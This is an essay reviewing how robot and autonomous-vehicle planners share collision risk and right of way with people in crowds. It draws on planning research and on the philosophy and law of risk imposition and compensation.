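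The altruistic version did worst overall. Compared with the collective version, it put the car at much greater risk without consistently making other people much safer. A planner that gives its own passengers no weight may therefore greatly increase their risk with little benefit to anyone else.

Considering other people's perspectives did not always make the car more cautious. In one merging scenario, the collective version accelerated into a narrow gap when it assumed that other drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed down and waited for a larger gap when it assumed that they couldn't. This suggests that a robot could move more freely by making its intentions easier to read.

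The evidence is limited to estimated risks. Other vehicles did not react to the car, and the researchers set other drivers' uncertainty by hand because models of it are still at an early stage. It is also debatable whether a driver's uncertainty should count as a risk to that driver. A car that keeps to a safe course is no more likely to hit a driver just because it is in their blind spot. But a driver who doesn't know the car is there can't help avoid a collision, and might swerve into it. Frightening people may be wrong in itself even when no collision is likely, though this is a different wrong from putting them at risk of injury.

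### One trip or a million

People who agree on how bad each outcome would be might still disagree about how much risk to take. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, traces some of this disagreement to the question of whom a machine acts for. It might act for its user or whoever would have made the decision before the machine existed, or it might act for the designers and regulators who control thousands of machines at once. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem.

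In Thoma's main example, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing lanes, so a planner that minimises expected deaths changes lanes.

Thoma thinks many human drivers would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. Their choice is risk-averse, meaning they accept a worse average result to avoid the worst possible one. If a car acts for its driver, there is a case for letting it make the same choice.

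If a company's cars face this choice 100,000 times, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. If the cases are independent, there is about a 0.7% chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250. The caution that seemed reasonable for one driver would therefore almost certainly kill more people across the fleet. Thoma concludes that machines acting for designers or regulators should be risk-neutral, meaning they should choose the option with the best average result.

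The effect of a collision limit similarly depends on whether it applies to one trip or to a whole fleet. If a delivery robot has a one-in-10,000 chance of hitting someone on each trip, a limit of 5% per trip allows it to go. A company whose robots make a million such trips should expect about 100 collisions and is virtually certain to have at least one. A 5% limit on the chance of any collision across the fleet would therefore forbid the whole service, just as a limit on the chance of ever punishing an innocent person would forbid criminal courts. The company could limit the rate of collisions instead, but it would then be accepting that its robots will hit people.

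Thoma's argument for risk neutrality depends on the cases being independent and the probabilities being accurate. But cars that run the same software share its mistakes. If the true chance of a fatal crash from changing lanes were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the policy would kill about 400 people, 100 more than staying in lane. More trips would not average out that error. Whoever is responsible for a fleet therefore has reason to test estimates carefully, and perhaps to leave a margin for mistakes, as well as to care about average results.

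The argument also doesn't show that harms to different people can always be traded against each other. Both options in the example risk killing someone, so a driver who accepts a constraint against killing can't satisfy it simply by staying in lane. But when the choice is between a small risk of death and a late parcel, only one option risks killing someone. A fleet manager can be risk-neutral about deaths without treating any number of minutes of delay as equivalent to a death.

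Thoma sees serious problems with both answers. Cars designed to match their users' caution will probably kill more people overall. Cars that follow a fleet-wide policy will sometimes do what their users would have refused to do, and will give companies or governments control over decisions that individuals once made. It would also be unfair to blame users for a choice that makes sense only for a fleet, or designers for extra deaths that result from respecting users' caution. Thoma therefore doubts that the two groups can simply share responsibility.

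### Who may choose the figure

At present, the engineers who build the planner often choose the weights and the maximum acceptable risk. Geisslinger and colleagues think these should come from a social consensus among road users. They suggest starting from the safety record of human drivers, though they expect people to demand more of machines. International guidance is little help in setting the maximum, since the United Nations body for vehicle rules says only that automated vehicles must not cause any "non-tolerable risk".

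Geisslinger surveyed 247 people to find out what they want. The questions described how risks might fall on different road users without telling participants which position they would be in. This follows the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people choose fairer rules when they don't know how the rules will affect them. The participants gave most weight to minimising total risk and little to equality. Geisslinger acknowledges that the participants were not representative of the public.

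A majority can't usually waive somebody else's right, so even a perfect survey would leave a problem for anyone who believes in rights against risk. According to Hölzer, Kirchmair and Paulo argue in their book about driverless cars that policy should take account of both public opinion and moral theory, and that neither is enough alone. Hölzer adds that engineers need a say, because a rule is useless if a car can't apply it, and recommends braking as the default response when a crash is imminent.

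Another possibility is adjustable risk settings, which Thoma notes a machine should arguably have if it acts for its user and reasonable people differ about risk. This works well when users bear the risk themselves, as an investor does with a trading program. But the owner of a delivery robot would be adjusting the risk to other people, such as a diner carrying a tray across its path, who would have no access to the settings.

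## Deciding who makes room for whom

The remaining remedies for freezing concern who has to move. When a robot and a diner are heading for the same gap, the robot can go around, the diner can step aside, or each can shift a little. A planner has to assume one of these outcomes whenever it predicts the diner's path. So when its designers choose a forecasting method, they also decide who gives way, even if they don't realize it.

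### Three assumptions about priority

A non-cooperative planner gives people priority, since the robot has to fit into whatever space they leave. Trautman compares this with two other ways of predicting a crowd:

| Who has priority | What the planner works out | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| People | Where people will go, whatever the robot does | p(f ∣ z) |
| The robot | Where people will go if the robot takes a given path | p(f ∣ z, f_R) |
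| Nobody in advance | Where the robot and the people will go together | p(f_R, f ∣ z) |

Here f stands for the people's paths, f_R for the robot's path and z for the measurements so far. The bar means "given".

A planner that gave the robot priority would seldom freeze. It could plan a straight path across the cafeteria and predict that the diners would move aside for the robot. Trautman rejects this approach because it assumes the robot can fully control the crowd, an assumption that would make the robot "obnoxious" and potentially dangerous.

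In the shared approach, which Trautman prefers, the planner treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. It looks for the most probable combination of everyone's paths, and the robot follows its own path from that combination.

### How a planner predicts shared adjustment

Trautman calls the shared model an interacting Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, here paths across a floor. Trautman fitted it to recorded tracks of people walking, so it assigns smooth paths a higher probability than jagged ones. If someone seems to be heading for the pizza counter, the planner treats the counter as an uncertain measurement of where their path will end.

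The model begins with a separate forecast for the robot and for each person, and multiplies them together with one extra term:

> p(f_R, f₁, …, fₙ ∣ z) = (1/Z) × ψ × p(f_R ∣ z) × p(f₁ ∣ z) × … × p(fₙ ∣ z)

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Without ψ, the formula would describe people and a robot who take no notice of one another. The interaction term ψ makes combinations of paths unlikely if they bring any two parties close together. For each pair at each time step, it contributes the factor

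> 1 − α exp(−d² ⁄ 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two. (The thesis plots the term with d squared, although its printed formula leaves out the square.) Trautman set α, the strength of the repulsion, between 0.9 and 0.99, and based h, the safety margin, on how closely pedestrians pass one another.

Suppose α is 0.99 and h is half a metre. The factor is 0.01 if two people are on the same spot, 0.40 if they are half a metre apart, 0.87 at one metre and almost 1 at two metres. The factors for successive steps multiply, so five steps spent half a metre apart make a combination about 100 times less likely. If the separate forecasts send a robot and a diner through the same spot, both paths usually bend in the most probable combination. The model makes contact very unlikely but never forbids it, so the term does not work like a collision limit.

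A simpler calculation shows how the model divides the work. Suppose a robot and a person approach each other along the same line and must be one metre apart when they pass. Each one's sideways position has a normal distribution centred on the line. The most probable way for them to end up a metre apart divides that metre in proportion to the squares of their standard deviations:

| Standard deviation, robot | Standard deviation, person | Robot moves | Planner expects person to move |
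|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 50 cm | 50 cm | 50 cm |
| 50 cm | 10 cm | 96 cm | 4 cm |
| 50 cm | 100 cm | 20 cm | 80 cm |

The second row shows what happens when someone refuses to give way or has not seen the robot. At first the planner predicts that the person will do half the work of avoiding a collision. As the robot gets closer, more measurements show the person walking straight on, and the forecast of their path narrows. Eventually the measurements outweigh the initial assumption that the person will yield, and the robot goes around them. Trautman says the robot did this in the dining hall.

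The third row shows a weakness in Trautman and Patel's approach. They treat the spread in the forecast of a person's path as "flexibility", meaning willingness to compromise about the route. But a forecast also spreads when the camera has a poor view. The robot might then move only 20 cm and leave the other 80 cm to someone whose movements it cannot predict well. Trautman and Patel concede that their model of flexibility is impoverished. The model also assumes that people are equally willing to pass on the left and on the right, which they usually are not.

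The robot's flexibility is partly a design choice. Trautman lets the robot's destination vary by an amount that suits the task, perhaps half a metre for carrying plates across a cafeteria but far less for a robotic arm inserting a rivet. This choice can bring a shared model very close to giving the robot priority. If an engineer gave the robot in the example a standard deviation of 10 cm and the person's stayed at 50 cm, the robot would move 4 cm and predict that the person would move 96 cm.

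Trautman and Patel also object to the fixed margin h because it changes everyone's flexibility by an amount unrelated to how they have been behaving. They replace it with a term calculated from the forecasts.

A harder problem is finding the best combination of paths. If each person can move in eight directions at each step, five people have about 4 × 10²² possible combinations over five steps. Trautman and Patel tested one planner that drew 100,000 combinations at random and used the best, and another that searched more systematically. In 17% of 181 short trips through recorded crowds, the random planner came closer to somebody than any two people in the recording came to each other. The systematic planner did so in 5% of trips. The random planner's routes were also about 50% longer. A planner that assumes people will cooperate must therefore also be able to find a path that uses their cooperation.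 The recorded people could not react to the robot, so the test does not show how either planner would do among people who can.

### Equal shares and changing shares

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA) sets each party's share of the adjustment in advance. Each party works out the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent a collision, then makes half of it. If two robots need to add 0.4 metres per second of sideways speed between them, each adds 0.2. Trautman cites work showing that robots are guaranteed not to collide if they all follow this rule.

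The guarantee depends on the other party doing its half of the avoiding. *HiCrowd* reports tests of ORCA in scenes built from recordings of pedestrians. When the simulated people followed the same rule as the robot, there were no collisions, although the robot ran out of time in 23% of runs. When the people replayed their recorded movements and ignored the robot, it hit somebody in 26% of runs. If a person doesn't respond, the robot can recalculate and make half of the adjustment that remains, but it may reach the person before it has adjusted enough.

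Equal shares seem fair between two robots on similar errands, but applying them to a robot and a person assumes that the robot's errand gives it as good a claim to the floor as the person has. An engineer can reply that the assumption is only a prediction, because people usually step aside for things that come towards them. That reply is a good defence of Trautman's model, which changes its prediction when someone keeps walking, but a weaker defence of a fixed half. Even an accurate prediction can be partly self-fulfilling, since a diner may step aside only because the robot kept coming.

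Sun and colleagues use a doorway example to argue that willingness to give way changes during an encounter. If they are right, no division of who makes room will be right if it is fixed in advance. Their planner gives each party a distribution over possible paths instead of a single path. It changes both distributions as little as possible from what each party would have preferred in an empty room, while meeting a safety requirement.

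Suppose the two are aiming for opposite halves of the doorway, with their expected paths 80 cm apart and a standard deviation of 40 cm each. They have about an 8% chance of ending up on the wrong side of each other. If both keep more strictly to their own side as they approach, and each standard deviation falls to 20 cm, the chance falls to about 0.2%, although neither expected path has moved. A planner that kept using the figures from the open room would miss this change.

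In the researchers' own example, both parties also start adjusting while they are farther from the door than with the other planners. The idea is plausible, but measuring a real pedestrian's changing willingness to make room would be much harder.

### Asking people to move

People in a hurry often ask others to let them through. In *L2B*, Nishimura and Yonetani (2020) let a simulated robot do the same by beeping. They describe the situation as a social dilemma. If the robot and the crowd both give way, everyone travels fairly safely and quickly. The robot does better still if it insists and the crowd yields, but if both insist, they will collide. If only the robot yields, it wastes time.

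The robot learned by trial and error when to beep and when to go round people. It earned up to one point for arriving and lost a quarter of a point for a collision. It also lost points for beeping at someone less than a metre away, and lost more the closer they were. The penalty at half a metre was a tenth of a point, so three such beeps lost it more points than hitting somebody, although a collision also ended the run and with it any chance of the point for arriving. These figures set how much disturbing people counted against reaching the goal, just as the weights in other planners set how much risk counts.

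The people and the robot started around a circle eight metres across and headed for the opposite side. Over 500 runs at each crowd size, the results were:

| People | Collisions, silent robot | Collisions, beeping robot | Timeouts, silent robot | Timeouts, beeping robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 8.6% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| 15 | 6.4% | 11.8% | 15.8% | 0.2% |
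| 20 | 18.4% | 9.4% | 11.6% | 0% |

Beeping almost eliminated timeouts, but with 10 or 15 people it nearly doubled the collision rate. The robot learned to beep less often in the densest crowd than among 15 people. Nishimura and Yonetani suggest that beeping too often in a packed space makes travel slower or less safe, because people have little room to move aside.

The simulated people were unusually compliant. At each beep, everyone within a metre in front of the robot moved directly away from it. Nishimura and Yonetani adapted this behaviour from a model of how panicking crowds escape a threat. The results therefore show what happens when a beep always frightens people into making way for the robot.

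The idea for the beep came from a device for blind travellers that warns people in their path. Blind travellers have a strong claim to this help, because they may find it difficult to get round a crowd and have as much right to be there as anybody else. A robot's claim depends on its errand. Most people would make way for a hospital robot carrying blood, but they could reasonably ignore one carrying advertisements.

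A robot can ask people to make room gently or more forcefully. Bernagozzi, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion-Aware Robot Tour Planning in Crowded Environments*, describe a planner that Daniel Dugas and three colleagues published in 2020. The robot moves normally, says aloud where it is going, or nudges forward, depending on how crowded the place is and how likely people seem to let it through. An announcement leaves people free to decide whether to move, but nudging gives them less choice because the robot presses towards anyone who stays put.

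### Leaving the robot to adapt

Other planners leave nearly all the adjusting to the robot. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) try to keep a robot out of places where it is likely to freeze. The robot's camera tracks the people ahead, and the planner picks out those who are moving closer to the robot. It predicts where they will be shortly and draws the smallest shape without inward bends that contains all those positions. If the robot is heading into that shape, it turns by the smallest angle needed to avoid it, or steers behind the nearest person.

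Passing behind people is considerate because it leaves the space in front of them clear. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues draw on research showing that people walk more slowly when they have less room ahead, so a robot that cuts across in front of them slows them slightly even if nobody has to dodge.

In one test, a single person walked towards the robot from three metres away and stopped in front of it. The robot froze every time with three other planners but never with Frozone. This shows the value of turning early, but the test didn't involve a crowd. In a simulated corridor with 15 people, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 60% of runs with Frozone, compared with 10% to 40% with the others.

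Sathyamoorthy and colleagues also report a large gain in "pedestrian-friendliness". Their measure gives 10 points for passing behind someone and otherwise equals the closest distance in metres, so Frozone, which is designed to pass behind people, was bound to score well. They use Frozone only up to about one person per square metre and switch to a learned planner in denser crowds. They acknowledge that a robot cannot completely avoid freezing unless people cooperate.

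The planner in *HiCrowd* lets the robot join people who are going its way. One part of the software, trained by trial and error, chooses a point for the robot to follow, and another steers towards it while keeping clear of people. During training, the robot earned a reward for matching the speed and direction of a nearby group. A 15-degree difference in direction cut that reward to 37% of its full value, and a 30-degree difference cut it to 2%.

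In tests with recorded pedestrians who ignored the robot, following groups cut the average journey from 41 seconds to 22. The robot stood still 0.1% of the time instead of 5.6%, and it no longer ran out of time. But collisions rose from 9% of runs to 12%. In artificial crowds of two opposing streams, collisions fell from 9% to 1%.

A robot that follows a group causes other people little extra trouble, because oncoming walkers have to make room for the group anyway. One of the rival planners instead steered the robot straight into an oncoming stream and forced groups of people to split up. But the robot can follow only if a stream of people is moving in its direction, and Trautman observed that streams rarely formed in the Caltech dining hall.

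Bernagozzi and colleagues have the robot avoid the crowd. In their example, a robot museum guide would reach a popular artwork at eleven o'clock, when the room is usually full, so it should visit the artwork later. The planner predicts ten possible paths for each person over the next 50 seconds. It uses these to estimate how crowded each section of the route will be, then chooses whether the robot should take a section now, go somewhere else first, or wait.

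They tested the planner in simulations based on recorded movements in a shopping centre. On the largest map, a tour averaged 109 seconds, compared with 132 seconds for a planner that assumed the current congestion would last. The exact saving depends on the researchers' choice to add ten seconds to the journey for each person the robot met on a section. Classing each section as empty or occupied worked about as well as using finer categories.

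This arrangement favors pedestrians the most, since any delay falls on the robot, which keeps out of their way. But the planner relies on sensors that can see everyone in the building, and some visitors may mind that more than a robot brushing past them. The arrangement also works only if the robot can postpone its errand or take another route, and a robot delivering lunch cannot wait until the cafeteria is empty.

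### The case for mutual risks

Moral philosophers and legal theorists ask a related question about when it is fair for one person to put another at risk without their agreement. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) raises the paralysis objection, that a right against every risk would forbid almost every action. He adds that requiring everyone's actual consent would be no better, because any resident could forbid everyone else to drive through town, and the drivers could forbid that resident to heat a house with coal. People would end up blocking one another from doing almost anything.

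Hansson's own proposal, a fair system of risk-taking, amounts to an exchange. A resident accepts a small risk from other people's driving and in return may impose a similar risk on them by driving.

Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, had used a similar idea to explain when the law should make someone pay for an injury. Two aircraft flying in the same area put each other at about the same risk of a collision, so neither pilot owes the other anything for a crash unless somebody was negligent. An aircraft also endangers the people beneath it, who pose no comparable risk to it. If it falls on a house, the aircraft's owner should pay even if nobody was careless. On this principle, people must bear the ordinary risks they all impose on one another, but can claim compensation for injuries from risks that go beyond those.

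Fletcher applies the principle to a court case from 1910, in which a captain kept a ship tied to a dock during a two-day storm. Putting to sea would have been foolhardy, and the court agreed that staying was reasonable. But the ship battered the dock, and the ship's owner had to pay $500 for the damage. Two ships tied to the same buoy would have been different, because each would have put the other at risk.

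The rival principle denies compensation when a risk does more good than harm overall. Fletcher (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, describes this rival as utilitarian and his own principle as Kantian. A delivery company might prefer the utilitarian principle, since the time its robots save could outweigh a few bruises. Hansson objects to that kind of sum with the example of a polluting factory. The factory may do more good than harm in total, but its neighbours bear all of the health risk while most of the economic benefit goes to people who live elsewhere.

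### Whether pedestrians are part of the exchange

The risks between a robot and a pedestrian are not obviously mutual. A pedestrian who trips over a delivery robot may break a wrist. The robot may lose a wheel, which costs its owner money but hurts nobody, and the owner is usually elsewhere. By Fletcher's standard, the pedestrian is more like the householder under the flight path than like the other pilot.

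One reply is that the robot may impose no more risk than pedestrians already impose on one another. People in a cafeteria bump into each other with trays and bags, and a light robot moving at a quarter of walking pace may do nothing worse. Fletcher argues similarly about household pets. Most people have pets, children or friends who create some risk for the neighbours, and these risks roughly cancel out, but someone who brings an unruly horse into the city creates a greater risk. A slow, light robot could count as a pet, while a heavy one moving as fast as a bicycle would be closer to the horse.

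Pets create mutual risks partly because so many people have them. By the same reasoning, the first delivery robots in a town would fail the test, but later ones might pass as robots became common. This result is awkward because a pedestrian who doesn't own a robot faces more risk as their number grows and still gets nothing in return.

Even a robot that fails Fletcher's test could still be allowed in crowds. The captain in the storm was allowed to use the dock but had to pay for the damage. Similarly, a company could send its robots through crowds if it compensated anyone they injured, whether or not the robot was at fault. This would avoid freezing without assuming that pedestrians had agreed to the risk. It would also give the company a reason to make its robots safer, for example by fitting softer bumpers. But the many people who only have to step aside would receive nothing, and Fletcher's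 principle gives them no claim because it is about injuries.

Adam Slavny, in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, argues that we have no compelling moral reason to care whether risks are mutual. Two other considerations override mutuality: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. Both usually count against the owner of a delivery robot, who chooses where and when it travels and receives most of the benefit. They would count less against a hospital robot, because its benefits go to patients. Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice*, likewise emphasises the fair division of the burdens and benefits of risky activities.

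People who make way for robots sometimes benefit from them. Diners may get their food sooner from a robot waiter, and people who never order parcels might benefit from fewer vans on the road. A defender of robots can add that the exchange doesn't have to balance on every trip, since people who don't drive still benefit from ambulances. That reply is convincing only if the benefits reach the people on the pavement. If robots mainly serve customers in one district while crossing another, the people in between are like the neighbours of Hansson's factory.

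Lack of consent is a weaker objection than it first seems, because pedestrians do not consent to being near each other's prams and suitcases either, and requiring them to would lead to Hansson's stalemate. How easily someone can avoid the robot still matters. Diners who dislike robot waiters can eat elsewhere, while residents have to use the pavement outside their front door. The museum visitors in the *HiCrowd* trial had no warning that they would meet a robot, and its camera could not see people beside or behind it.

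The strongest objection to reciprocal avoidance is that some people cannot do their share. It leaves half the work to someone who may be blind, using a wheelchair on a narrow pavement, or unaware of the robot. *HiCrowd* acknowledges that people may overlook a small robot and not react in time. A deaf person will not hear a beep, and a blind person who hears one may not know which way to move.

Trautman's model protects such people to some extent, because the robot goes round anyone who keeps walking straight on. But the robot needs time to detect this. Suppose it is travelling at one metre per second and is five metres from a blind person walking towards it at 1.3 metres per second. If the planner takes one second to infer that the person will not yield, they will by then be 2.7 metres apart and will meet in another 1.2 seconds. A robot with clear space beside it can still get out of the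 way, but one in a crowd may have nowhere to go. The planner might also wrongly classify someone who slows down because they are frail as giving way.

A robot that does all the adapting can also misjudge slow walkers. Frozone measures which way people are walking but calculates their speed from the space ahead of them, assuming that everyone has the same height and stride. With plenty of room, the assumed speed is 1.3 metres per second, so the planner would predict that an elderly person walking at 0.6 metres per second will cover 2.6 metres in two seconds, when they would cover only 1.2. If the robot was steering to pass behind them, the person could still be in its way. Repeated measurements would probably correct the mistake, and measuring each person's speed directly would be a simple improvement.

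A shared planner could also be unfair to polite people. If it chooses the easiest way through, it will tend to send the robot past whoever gives way most readily, so those people will do most of the stepping aside. Hansson gives a much graver example of why the smallest total burden is not always fair. A repairman can stop a gas leak in a factory but would have a 90% chance of dying, or the gas can be released, exposing 10,000 neighbours to a 0.1% chance of death each. Sending the repairman means fewer expected deaths, 0.9 compared with 10, but Hansson thinks a rational person might refuse to send him because it is unfair to put so much risk on one individual. A few extra sidesteps are trivial by comparison, but a resident who meets the same robots every day might reasonably resent always being the one to move.

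Engineers could address several of these objections by making the robot yield by default and use only the space that people have already opened. It would still benefit from cooperation without relying on anyone to provide it. If it got stuck on an urgent errand, it could say aloud where it needed to go and treat silence as a refusal. However, a robot on an ordinary errand would sometimes have to wait at the edge of a full cafeteria until lunch was over.
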